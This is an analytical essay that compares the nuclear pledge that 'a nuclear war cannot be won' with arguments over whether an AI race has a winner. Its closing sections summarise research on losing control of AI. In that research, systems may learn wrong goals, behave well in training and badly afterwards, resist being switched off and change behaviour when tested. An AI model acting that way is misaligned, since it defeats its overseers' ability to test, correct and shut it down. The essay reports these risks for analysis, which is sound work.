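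Putin and Xi Jinping followed on 28 June with a statement marking the twentieth anniversary of their countries' friendship treaty. According to the journalist John Gittings (2022), in *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States*, the English version reads "nuclear war has no winners and should never be unleashed", and the Chinese foreign ministry left the passage out of its summary of the statement.

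Campaigners had worked for these statements. Before Biden and Putin met, dozens of experts and former officials urged them to repeat the formula. The European Leadership Network's *Impact case study* records that China had for several years wanted all five recognised nuclear powers to affirm it jointly, and that Russia said it had asked Donald Trump in 2018 to make a joint affirmation with Putin. After June 2021 only Britain and France had yet to affirm the formula. Campaign groups appealed to Boris Johnson and Emmanuel Macron by name in NTI's *Leadership Groups Call on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom*. In December the European Leadership Network's members sent Macron a private letter, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, recorded a video for the online campaign.

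### What Britain and France feared

British and French officials seldom defended their reluctance in public. The European Leadership Network found that they gave two contradictory arguments in private. Some said the sentence would change nothing because their policy already implied it, while others expected it to bring pressure for changes they did not want. The disarmament researcher Oliver Meier heard a third argument, that Russia and China could not be trusted to mean it (*Why non-nuclear weapon states attach importance to a P5 affirmation*, 2021).

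The worry about pressure came from how small nuclear powers practise deterrence. Britain and France cannot hope to outlast Russia in a long exchange of nuclear strikes. In Meier's account, they could "win" only by convincing an attacker, through signals before and during a war, that they would escalate to nuclear weapons. A prime minister's signature on a statement that nuclear war "must never be fought" makes that threat slightly harder to believe.

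Their resistance counts against the sceptics' view. A government that expected the statement to have no consequences would have signed in June and enjoyed the praise, but these two held out for six months while campaigners embarrassed them. Still, the consequences they feared do not seem to have followed. According to *Nuclear deterrence*, a collection from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), Macron has since announced a concept of "forward deterrence", and France is seeking partners for it.

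### Why the five powers signed in January 2022

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that already had them agreed to negotiate towards disarmament. The members meet every few years to review progress. The tenth of these conferences was due to open in January 2022 after several postponements, and the five had little progress to show.

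Their senior officials met in Paris on 2 and 3 December and agreed on a joint communiqué. The French ambassador Yann Hwang told other governments that it was the first for many years (*Déclaration de la France en tant que coordinatrice du format P5*, 2022). The P5 had prepared the leaders' statement for the eve of the conference. When the pandemic delayed the conference again, they published the statement anyway, on 3 January.

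The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI considered placating these critics one of the motives. Gittings suspected a more specific motive, that the five now needed better propaganda against a rival treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. They had jointly denounced that treaty in 2018, but it had come into force a year before the statement, and 59 states had ratified it. *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), an article from the Russian think tank PIR Center, reports that Russia also claimed to have initiated the statement. It notes that the closing words about respecting each other's "security interests and concerns" suited Moscow, which was about to open talks with Washington and NATO on its demands for security guarantees.

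The European Leadership Network's director credits the network's lobbying, especially in France, for the statement. That lobbying may have helped there, but campaigners had been asking for such a statement for some time, and the conference better explains why all five states agreed that winter.

### The five-power text, clause by clause

The White House's *P5 statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022) lists avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states and reducing strategic risks as the leaders' "foremost responsibilities". The first covers conventional as well as nuclear war, as the 1985 statement did, but only among the five, so it excludes an attack on a country without nuclear weapons.

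After the formula, the leaders limit its effect by adding that, until nuclear weapons are abolished, the weapons should deter aggression, prevent war and serve "defensive purposes". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, objected in *On Nuclear Weapons, Actions Belie Reassuring Words* (January 2022) that this language is broad enough to cover nuclear use against many non-nuclear threats. Tarja Cronberg, a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out in a collection of reactions from the European Leadership Network that, of the five, only China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If the weapons were purely defensive, she argued, all five could make that promise. She added that a few hundred weapons are enough to deter a nuclear attack, while the United States and Russia had thousands. The sentence about defensive purposes may have allowed Britain and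 France to sign, since it describes their existing policy.

In the third paragraph the five stress the importance of "preserving and complying with" their arms agreements and quote their duty under Article VI of the treaty to negotiate an end to the arms race. Gittings noticed that in March 2020 their foreign ministers had left out the words about ending the race, so this text was stronger. But the restored words describe an obligation the governments had already had for half a century.

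The leaders then say that they will strengthen safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use, and repeat earlier assurances that they do not aim their nuclear weapons at one another or at any other country. The assurance about targeting is probably the emptiest promise in the document, although it sounds the most concrete, because a missile's target is data that its crew can change quickly and that no rival can inspect. Each of the five could keep this promise and still have a full set of war plans.

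Finally, they say they want better conditions for disarmament, with "the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons", and intend to prevent an arms race "that would benefit none and endanger all". Those last words are the closest the nuclear powers have come to jointly declaring an arms race unwinnable. SIPRI remarked that it was rather late to prevent the race, because the five were already in one. China was expanding its arsenal and the other four were modernising theirs. The statement also lacked the 1985 pledge not to seek military superiority.

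### What happened after January 2022

Jennifer Knox (2022), in *UN Security Council Members Pledge to Avoid Nuclear War*, wrote on 11 January that with tension rising over Ukraine the pledge seemed "ominous rather than reassuring". Russia invaded on 24 February, 52 days after Putin endorsed the statement. On 27 February he ordered Russia's deterrent forces onto a special alert, the second of four levels of readiness according to the French journal *Revue Politique et Parlementaire*. He also threatened anyone tempted to intervene with consequences they had never seen in their history.

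Jean-Louis Lozier, a retired French vice-admiral, uses the term "aggressive sanctuarisation" in *Ukraine : un changement d'ère nucléaire* (2022) for cases where a nuclear power attacks a neighbour and threatens to use its nuclear weapons to keep others from helping. The invasion did not break the letter of the January statement, because Ukraine is not a nuclear-weapon state and Putin did not fight a nuclear war. A shared belief that nuclear war would be ruinous may have helped him, since it gave Ukraine's supporters a reason to be cautious.

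Russian officials used the formula in this way. In a statement on 2 November 2022, reported in The Moscow Times' *Russia says top priority is to avoid clash of nuclear powers* (2022), the foreign ministry said Russia was "strictly and consistently guided" by it and told the other nuclear powers to stop infringing on each other's vital interests.

The ministry also repeated the conditions for using nuclear weapons. According to the news agency TASS, Russia might use them in response to weapons of mass destruction, or to a conventional attack that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. In November 2024 Putin approved a looser rule, under which a conventional attack need only pose a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity. Ifri (2025) interprets the new doctrine as part of an attempt to rebuild the credibility of Russian deterrence that culminated in the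 firing of a new missile, the Oreshnik. Russia had already suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

China's arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads. In 2024 American intelligence agencies called this build-up China's "most rapid expansion and ambitious modernization", according to the Washington Examiner's *China dismisses Trump hopes of trilateral denuclearization talks with Russia*. Chinese and American officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but Beijing declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. China also refuses to join the reductions. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in February 2026 that joining would be "neither fair nor reasonable" while China's forces were so much smaller than America's, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026).

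New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits while the two sides negotiated a successor. Trump did not accept, and his officials called instead for talks that included China. The United States and Russia now have no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons for the first time since the 1970s. Trump had already ordered the Pentagon to prepare to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with Russia and China.

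All of this shows that the sentence did not restrain its signers, but not that it made them less careful. Most of the weapons were already in development when they signed.

### The Shenzhen declaration of November 2026

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The official text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, more production of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from bodies such as the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. In the fourth, the three presidents reaffirm the formula and add, without giving a date, that their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

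Compared with the earlier joint texts, little remains around the sentence.

| | Geneva, 1985 | Five powers, 2022 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War of any kind between the signers | Importance of preventing it | Avoiding it a "foremost" responsibility | Not mentioned |
| Military superiority | Both sides promise not to seek it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Arms reductions | Proposed cut of 50 per cent | Disarmament as the "ultimate goal" | Not mentioned |
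| Next step | Arms talks already under way | Dialogue, and the treaty duty to negotiate | Dialogue with no date |

Putin told reporters afterwards that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump spoke of wanting to reduce nuclear weapons and finding it hard, and said that he and Xi had agreed on the value of guardrails for AI. He told Fox News that morning that the Chinese were willing to stop building if he gave up 2,000 weapons, and that a country needs only "about ten".

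Kimball responded for the campaigners in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). He called the result "useful but woefully insufficient" and weaker than the 2022 statement, because the leaders had dropped the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He also did not think the dialogue was new, because the five powers have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Kimball wanted all five to freeze the size of their forces and add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers, a sacrifice their rivals could observe.

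Shane Croucher was harsher in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). He pointed out that when Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1987, they welcomed an agreement to set up risk reduction centres in both capitals, whereas the new dialogue had no venue or agenda. He saw Trump's testing order and China's growing arsenal as signs that the signers were pushing the world closer to the war they had renounced.

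The one hint of movement was that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate. The Arms Control Association noticed the omission. Xi may have left the condition out to be polite as host, and only a date for the talks would show whether China's position has changed.

### How a signer can believe the sentence and still build

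Insincerity is the simplest explanation of this record, but a government that sincerely believes the sentence would still have reasons to prepare for nuclear war. Its threat to retaliate deters a rival only if the rival thinks the government might carry it out. To make the threat believable, the government needs weapons that would survive an attack, crews that have rehearsed their orders, and perhaps some options short of destroying a continent. From outside, these look the same as preparations to fight and win.

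Gray and Payne resolved this tension in 1980 by dropping the belief. They wrote that it was "essential for intelligent defense planning" to recognise that war at any level can be won or lost. Most governments have kept both the belief and the plans. Gittings thinks they cannot honestly keep both. He argues that if a nuclear war must never be fought, deterrence is either a bluff or a genuine threat to do something that must never happen.

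A defender can reply, as Reagan did, that the only value of the weapons is to make sure they are never used. The threat is conditional, and if it works it never has to be carried out. This is a good answer until deterrence fails, when the government must either abandon the threat or fight a war it has already declared unwinnable.

The Russian version of the formula may avoid part of the difficulty. Some English-language reports translate the ministry's November 2022 statement as "must never be fought", and others as "must never be unleashed". Under the second wording, only the side that starts a nuclear war breaks the rule, because a government that retaliates fights the war without unleashing it.

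The Pentagon's plans for 2026 show how much nuclear planning the sentence still allows. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes guidance, previewed by officials in August, that would give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for a battlefield or region. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, accepted that because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". He concluded that the United States needed "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises in which its own survival was not at stake. Three months later Trump signed the Shenzhen declaration.

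Colby's position contradicts the sentence only if firing a few tactical weapons counts as "a nuclear war", and the leaders have not defined the term in any of the joint texts. The critics cited by the Congressional Research Service raised the same ambiguity in 2021. But accepting that nobody can dominate may also have encouraged restraint. According to NBC News, the review behind the guidance will put less weight on destroying enemy missiles before they can land, a mission that has long driven the arms race. Some in Washington object because they think a threat to use small weapons is credible only from a country with superiority in large ones.

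The formula can even give governments a reason to build more weapons. A nuclear war has no winner as long as both sides can retaliate after a first strike, and a government may decide that it needs more missiles to keep that ability. Kimball acknowledges in the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that China is enlarging its arsenal to make sure it can retaliate. The Pentagon, meanwhile, is developing new interceptors against long-range missiles, and both countries can say that they are only preserving deterrence.

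SIPRI worked out what a government that meant the sentence would do. It would promise not to use nuclear weapons first, keep a limited force suited to retaliation, and give up tactical weapons. The United States would also agree to negotiate over its missile defences, which might reduce the incentive for China and Russia to develop weapons that evade them. Of the five signers, only China had a no-first-use policy in January 2022, and none of the other four has adopted one since.

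### The reply from 2022

The European Leadership Network presented the sentence as an opening for concrete steps, and the campaigners never claimed that it would retire weapons by itself. Andrey Baklitskiy, a consultant to the PIR Center, said that it is banal for the five powers to call nuclear war bad, but that it is time to start worrying when they cannot even say so.

Their best evidence comes from the war in Ukraine, when other governments could judge Putin's threats against a text he had signed and Russia had proposed. Russian officials also cited it. In late April 2022, days after Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov warned the West not to underestimate the risk of nuclear conflict, his ministry's head of non-proliferation said that nuclear powers must keep to the logic of the January statement. The Business Standard's *Russia says risks of nuclear war must be kept to minimum* reported the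 remark.

The pressure peaked that autumn. On 14 November Biden and Xi met in Bali and, by the American account, agreed again that a nuclear war should never be fought and can never be won, and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Two days later the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and China, said in its summit statement, "The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." This goes further than the formula, which does not mention threats. Lavrov called the statement "politicized", the Arms Control Association reported.

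The Kremlin had already softened its tone when Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed the January statement on 2 November 2022. Putin had said on 27 October that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 6* (2022), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, describes senior Russian officials as collectively toning down their nuclear rhetoric. At most, the statement probably gave them a respectable way to back down, since they could return to a position of their own instead of yielding to a Western demand. Putin still loosened Russia's nuclear doctrine two years later.

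The other reply is that no state has used a nuclear weapon since the signings, but none did in the four decades between Nagasaki and Geneva either, or in the three decades when presidents did not repeat the formula. Ifri judged in 2025 that the chance of a limited Russian strike in Ukraine had been very low even before Trump returned to office. Sceptics also expected the weapons to stay unused, because they think fear of retaliation restrains leaders whatever they sign.

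## The view that an AI race has a winner

A nuclear war has no winner because its victim can still retaliate. Falling behind in AI does not by itself give a state any way to hurt the leader. Many people who build AI, or advise governments about it, think whoever comes first will gain a very large and possibly permanent advantage. Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House committee in April 2026 that whoever has the strongest models and computing infrastructure would probably win "not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". *The US-China AI war heats up* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quotes him and also reports a plea from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, for the United States to keep "a decisive lead".

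The most ambitious proposal of this kind came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs, partly from fear that Germany would build them first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecast of the same year reportedly influenced officials in Washington, gave the reason for hurrying: "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage."

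### What the view assumes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the view but set it out more carefully than most of its supporters do. They say it rests on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon; whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will gain a decisive advantage; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing for it or soon will be.

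Most people who doubt that the race has a winner doubt that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book made the idea well known, defined such an advantage as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a finish, and that nobody speaks of a GDP race. If AGI brought large benefits but no decisive advantage, the countries behind could resist the leader together and might eventually catch up. According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, however, American national security circles tend to picture a sprint that ends within a few years, when one country introduces AGI.

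### How a lead of months could grow

The argument starts from the fact that AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI. A laboratory with better systems then does its research faster, which gives it even better systems.

Suppose that two laboratories follow the same path and one is six months behind. At a steady pace, the leader is ahead by half a year of progress, which is rarely enough to dominate anybody. Now suppose that at some point on the path AI makes research ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches that point, the leader has spent six months making what would once have been five years of progress. The follower is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap in progress is ten times as large.

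But the follower also speeds up when it reaches the same point, so the leader has about six months to use its advantage. The lead in calendar time grows only if the follower progresses more slowly than the leader did, for instance because it lacks chips or because the leader sabotages its work. Alperovitch calls computing power the most important input to winning and wants strict enforcement of the ban on selling advanced chips to China. On this argument, the ban matters more than today's delay to Chinese laboratories suggests, because a delay during the period of rapid progress would set them back much further.

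Nobody knows how long the fast stretch would last. In issue 473 of his newsletter *Import AI* (September 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarised the work of Toby Ord, a philosopher who has modelled this kind of "intelligence explosion". Ord expects research to speed up as AI takes it over and then to level off, because training a new generation of models takes some minimum time, however clever the researchers are, and because hardware, algorithms and training data all have limits. If he is right, a leader's advantage would be greatest in the middle and would shrink as both sides neared the same ceiling. The middle could still be dangerous, since in Ord's example a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress every year.

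The leader would then have to turn better AI into power over its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the usual reasoning, in which large numbers of AI systems take over most labour, speed up science and improve government decisions, and the resulting economic and technological superiority leads to military superiority. Cyber superiority would probably come first, because attacking a rival's computer networks needs mainly software. New weapons and a larger economy need factories and power stations, which take time to build even with excellent designs.

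There is already some evidence for cyber superiority. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that the ability of his company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find and exploit software weaknesses had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He wrote that this ability proved AI models are now tools of "strategic consequence". He expected another year or two of progress at the usual rate to bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI that matches the best human experts in most fields and runs in very many copies.

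### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its staff took no payment for the assessment. They worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

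METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

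Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains why a doubling of progress implies a much larger change in what researchers can do. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because companies spend more computing power on training them and because researchers find better methods. If the two had contributed equally, and total progress doubled while spending grew as before, better methods would have to be arriving three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If it matters as much as their labour, tripling the discoveries takes three squared, or nine, times the labour. Cotra estimates a range of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because researchers make the easy discoveries first and keeping up the new pace takes more work each month. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain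 at about twelvefold.

Her calculation also supports the sceptics. If ten times the labour produces only twice the progress, computing power is limiting research, and a follower with plenty of chips but weaker AI assistants is closer to the leader than you would expect from the tenfold difference in labour.

Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, and thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Recent forecasts have been too low. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted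 the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The redactions go well beyond that. METR reports that Anthropic withheld "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways. Outsiders can therefore check only the weaker part of the case. Within that part, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when analysts include models from all developers. Possible reasons for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. With 1.4, Cotra's method gives researchers a gain of a little over three, compared with nine for a doubling.

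Even at its highest, the estimate does not show that an AI race has a winner. It covers tasks with clear answers, and Ben Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts that anyone yet knows how far it applies to messier work. It describes one company over one year, and a competitor could be accelerating just as much as Anthropic. It also does not show whether better benchmark scores can be turned into power over another state.

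The assessment suggests that a lead could be hard to see. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. A foreign government without this data could not tell how far behind it was. Anthropic says it redacted information because it "could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that a good part of its lead consists of secrets that a rival can steal.

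A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, meaning progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thought the company had crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models.

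### Why the laboratories want democracies to arrive first

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies such as the United States developing AGI before authoritarian states such as China do. The fear is that an authoritarian government with a decisive advantage would use it to entrench censorship and surveillance at home and impose them abroad, and that nobody could reverse this. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz went further and called Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk" of AI.

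Amodei's position is less simple, and it has changed during 2026. In January he published an essay on what he calls the adolescence of technology. According to Semafor, he argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he wanted controls on exporting chips to China. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still wrote that refusing to build the technology "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he now added that the pace of improvement had to slow so that work on preventing harm could keep up. David Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably.

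If a lead gives its holder room to slow down, both positions follow from the belief that the race has a winner. A laboratory six months ahead can work on safety for three months and stay in front, while one that is level with its rival would fall behind if it paused at all. This is the best reason for a cautious person to want democracies ahead. The argument holds only if the leader uses its lead to be cautious, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to extend it.

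The heads of laboratories also have money at stake. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against regulation, including rules on training AI with copyrighted material. These interests are a reason to check what the heads of laboratories say against other evidence, but they do not refute it, and a slowdown would cost Anthropic money too.

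In his June essay, Amodei warned that powerful AI could allow a sudden seizure of power inside a democracy, for example through an automated drone army that obeys unlawful orders human soldiers would refuse. This complicates his case for letting democracies reach powerful AI first. An advantage large enough to dominate China would also be large enough to dominate Americans, so his case depends on those countries remaining democracies afterwards. He proposed that autonomous weapons should answer to the courts, Congress and senior human commanders.

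### RAND's case for keeping options open

RAND, a research organisation that has advised the American government since the early Cold War, took a more cautious line in 2026. In a paper on "an uncertain path to superintelligence", its researchers treat it as unknown whether the race has a winner and recommend a Freedom of Action strategy. According to Clark's summary, the strategy aims to keep the United States able to secure its advantage while ensuring "humanity's survival with agency", and to spend money now so that a later president can still choose among very different policies.

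The researchers lay out seven of these policies. At one extreme, the United States leads and suppresses everyone else's AI. At the other, it halts its own most advanced work and uses every means, including force if necessary, to stop foreign programmes. The options in between include a joint project with China, a worldwide moratorium that inspectors can verify, and acceleration, in which markets are expected to produce safety along the way. The best choice depends on five questions that nobody can yet answer.

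| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to being too dangerous to be worth it? | Buy time and build defences | The case for speed gets stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can rivals agree to hold back? | Cooperation becomes possible | Only coercion could restrain them |
| Can one state gain a decisive advantage and keep it? | Acting alone may be sensible | Nobody can dictate terms |
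| Can technology controls stop a rival's programme? | Deterrence becomes possible | Rivals can press on regardless |

RAND recommends spending in four areas. The first is AI safety and preparing society for disruption. The second is the means to see what AI systems can do at home and abroad, and to check whether others are keeping an agreement. The third is an overhaul of the national security agencies, and the fourth is helping citizens, firms and officials to respond, with emergency plans prepared in advance. Much of this would be useful whether or not the race has a winner. Clark thinks the United States is following the acceleration policy, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on the brakes.

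The summary omits a drawback of freedom of action. To keep the option of dominance, the United States has to stay ahead, and to Beijing that looks the same as trying to win. Gorbachev had the same difficulty with SDI. Reagan said he was not building it for superiority, but Gorbachev had no way to check.

### What the view implies for a declaration

An AI counterpart to the Reagan–Gorbachev formula would state that nobody can win the race. Anyone who thinks the race has a winner has to reject that statement, even if they accept part of the rule against racing, as Amodei does when he asks for a slower pace. Anyone who agrees with RAND that the question is open could not honestly sign it either, because they would be claiming knowledge that nobody has.

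Signing could also do harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express the view as a set of payoffs, in which only the order matters. A state that races alone gets 4. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). Both would still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint declaration doesn't change these payoffs, so nothing changes if both governments sign and keep racing. If one of them believes the declaration and slows down, its payoff falls from 2 to 0 and its rival's rises to 4.

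Within days of Amodei's proposal, Elliot Leavy (2026) objected to it on these grounds in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The risk would probably be greater for the United States than for China. British and French officials hesitated over the nuclear sentence because they expected campaigners to use it against them. An American president who declared an AI race unwinnable would face the same pressure from Congress, the press and the laboratories' staff, while Xi Jinping would face much less.

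An agreement that each side can check would not require either to trust what the other says it believes, but it would not suit both equally. Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze in 1982, arguing that it would lock in a Soviet lead. A verified freeze on AI today would lock in an American lead, so by the same reasoning Beijing should be the one to refuse it.

### Whether the winner could use its lead

All of this depends on the leader having an advantage it can use. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He asks which abilities the leader would be ahead in, by how much and for how long, and why that lead should outweigh factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics.

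A lead in AI would be hard to turn into dominance over a nuclear-armed rival. China could be years behind in AI and still have missiles able to destroy American cities. To dominate it, the United States would have to find its submarines, disable its command systems or intercept its missiles, and a president would have to trust that this would work the first time. Superintelligence could perhaps do it, but the leading country would have to act in the months before its rival caught up, while the rival was getting better at hiding its weapons.

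The Manhattan Project gives this view little support either. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union brought Eastern Europe under communist rule. Supporters of the race can answer that atomic bombs did not help to design better bombs, whereas AI helps with almost everything, including building the next AI. This difference makes a decisive advantage more likely than it was in 1945, but it does not show that anyone could use that advantage.

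Belief in a decisive advantage is dangerous even if it is mistaken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the risks, because a state that expects its rival to dominate it has a reason to attack first, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise to leave it alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address this danger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also published by RAND. They argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, and that the United States should become resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. Their model is the set of measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack removed the incentive to strike first, and a country that could survive coming second in AI would similarly have less need to hurry. By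 this reasoning, the race has a winner partly because the countries likely to lose have not prepared for a rival's breakthrough.

The advantage must also be safe for its holder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as putting speed before other aims, which means giving up some caution. Supporters reply that slowing down would not help much. They argue that safety keeps pace with ability because researchers learn to make AI act as its makers intend mainly by studying powerful systems, and increasingly by using them in the research. Amodei, whose company has done a good deal of this research, now says that safety has not kept pace and needs more time. Bauschard finds a contradiction in an essay that warns of AI escaping human control and also urges the United States to stay ahead in building it. Amodei can answer that a leader has more room to be careful than a follower. That does not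 answer Bauschard's question of why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength.

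## The view that everyone loses an AI race

In July 2026 Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, feared that in an international AI race "it is likely that no nation will win, and we will all lose together". This is close to Reagan and Gorbachev's agreed statement that a nuclear war cannot be won, though Carroll thought a shared defeat only likely. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects this and other comments from people who had just signed a public letter about the pace of AI.

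People give three separate arguments that everyone loses an AI race. A developer in a hurry could lose control of the AI it builds. A rival that expects the leader to dominate it could attack or sabotage the leader before the race ends. And if a country wins, the few people in charge of its AI could end up in control of the country.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, concentrate on war and loss of control. Their other risk is that China overtakes the United States. That is a good reason for Americans not to start a race, but China would still win. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make all three arguments, and treat the dangers as barriers that a state would have to clear one after another. They take two assumptions from people who want to race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage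 and that governments would understand this. They ask what follows from these assumptions without trying to prove them.

### Haste and loss of control

A system that gave its owner a decisive advantage could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power, including its owner's. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the greater the advantage a system offers, the more harm it would do if it escaped control, and they think it would also be more likely to escape. Rivals could match a slow improvement or intervene to stop it, so a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast towards the end. Developers would then have very little time to learn how to control each new system, and a method that worked on one generation might fail on a much more capable one. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that anyone who expects a decisive winner should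 rate the danger higher than someone who expects gradual progress.

Rendall and colleagues explain why control of AI might fail. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and developers mostly cannot tell which goal a system has learned. A system with the wrong goal might behave well in training and badly afterwards. It might seek resources and resist being switched off even if it were not hostile to people, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and impossible to reach once the system is off. The most advanced systems can already often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour.

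*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a point at which AI does all the research that improves AI. Its example is an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Engineers could not safely rely on trial and error, because large tests of the later stages would themselves risk disaster. The paper says that if people start such a process at full speed, "losing control is highly likely and the default". It bases this judgement on the weakness of present safeguards and offers no calculation.

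Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) is more cautious about the same stage. Models might find better ways of making AI do what people intend, or be wise enough to stop. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's models might compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Favaro and Clark are least certain about this part of their forecast.

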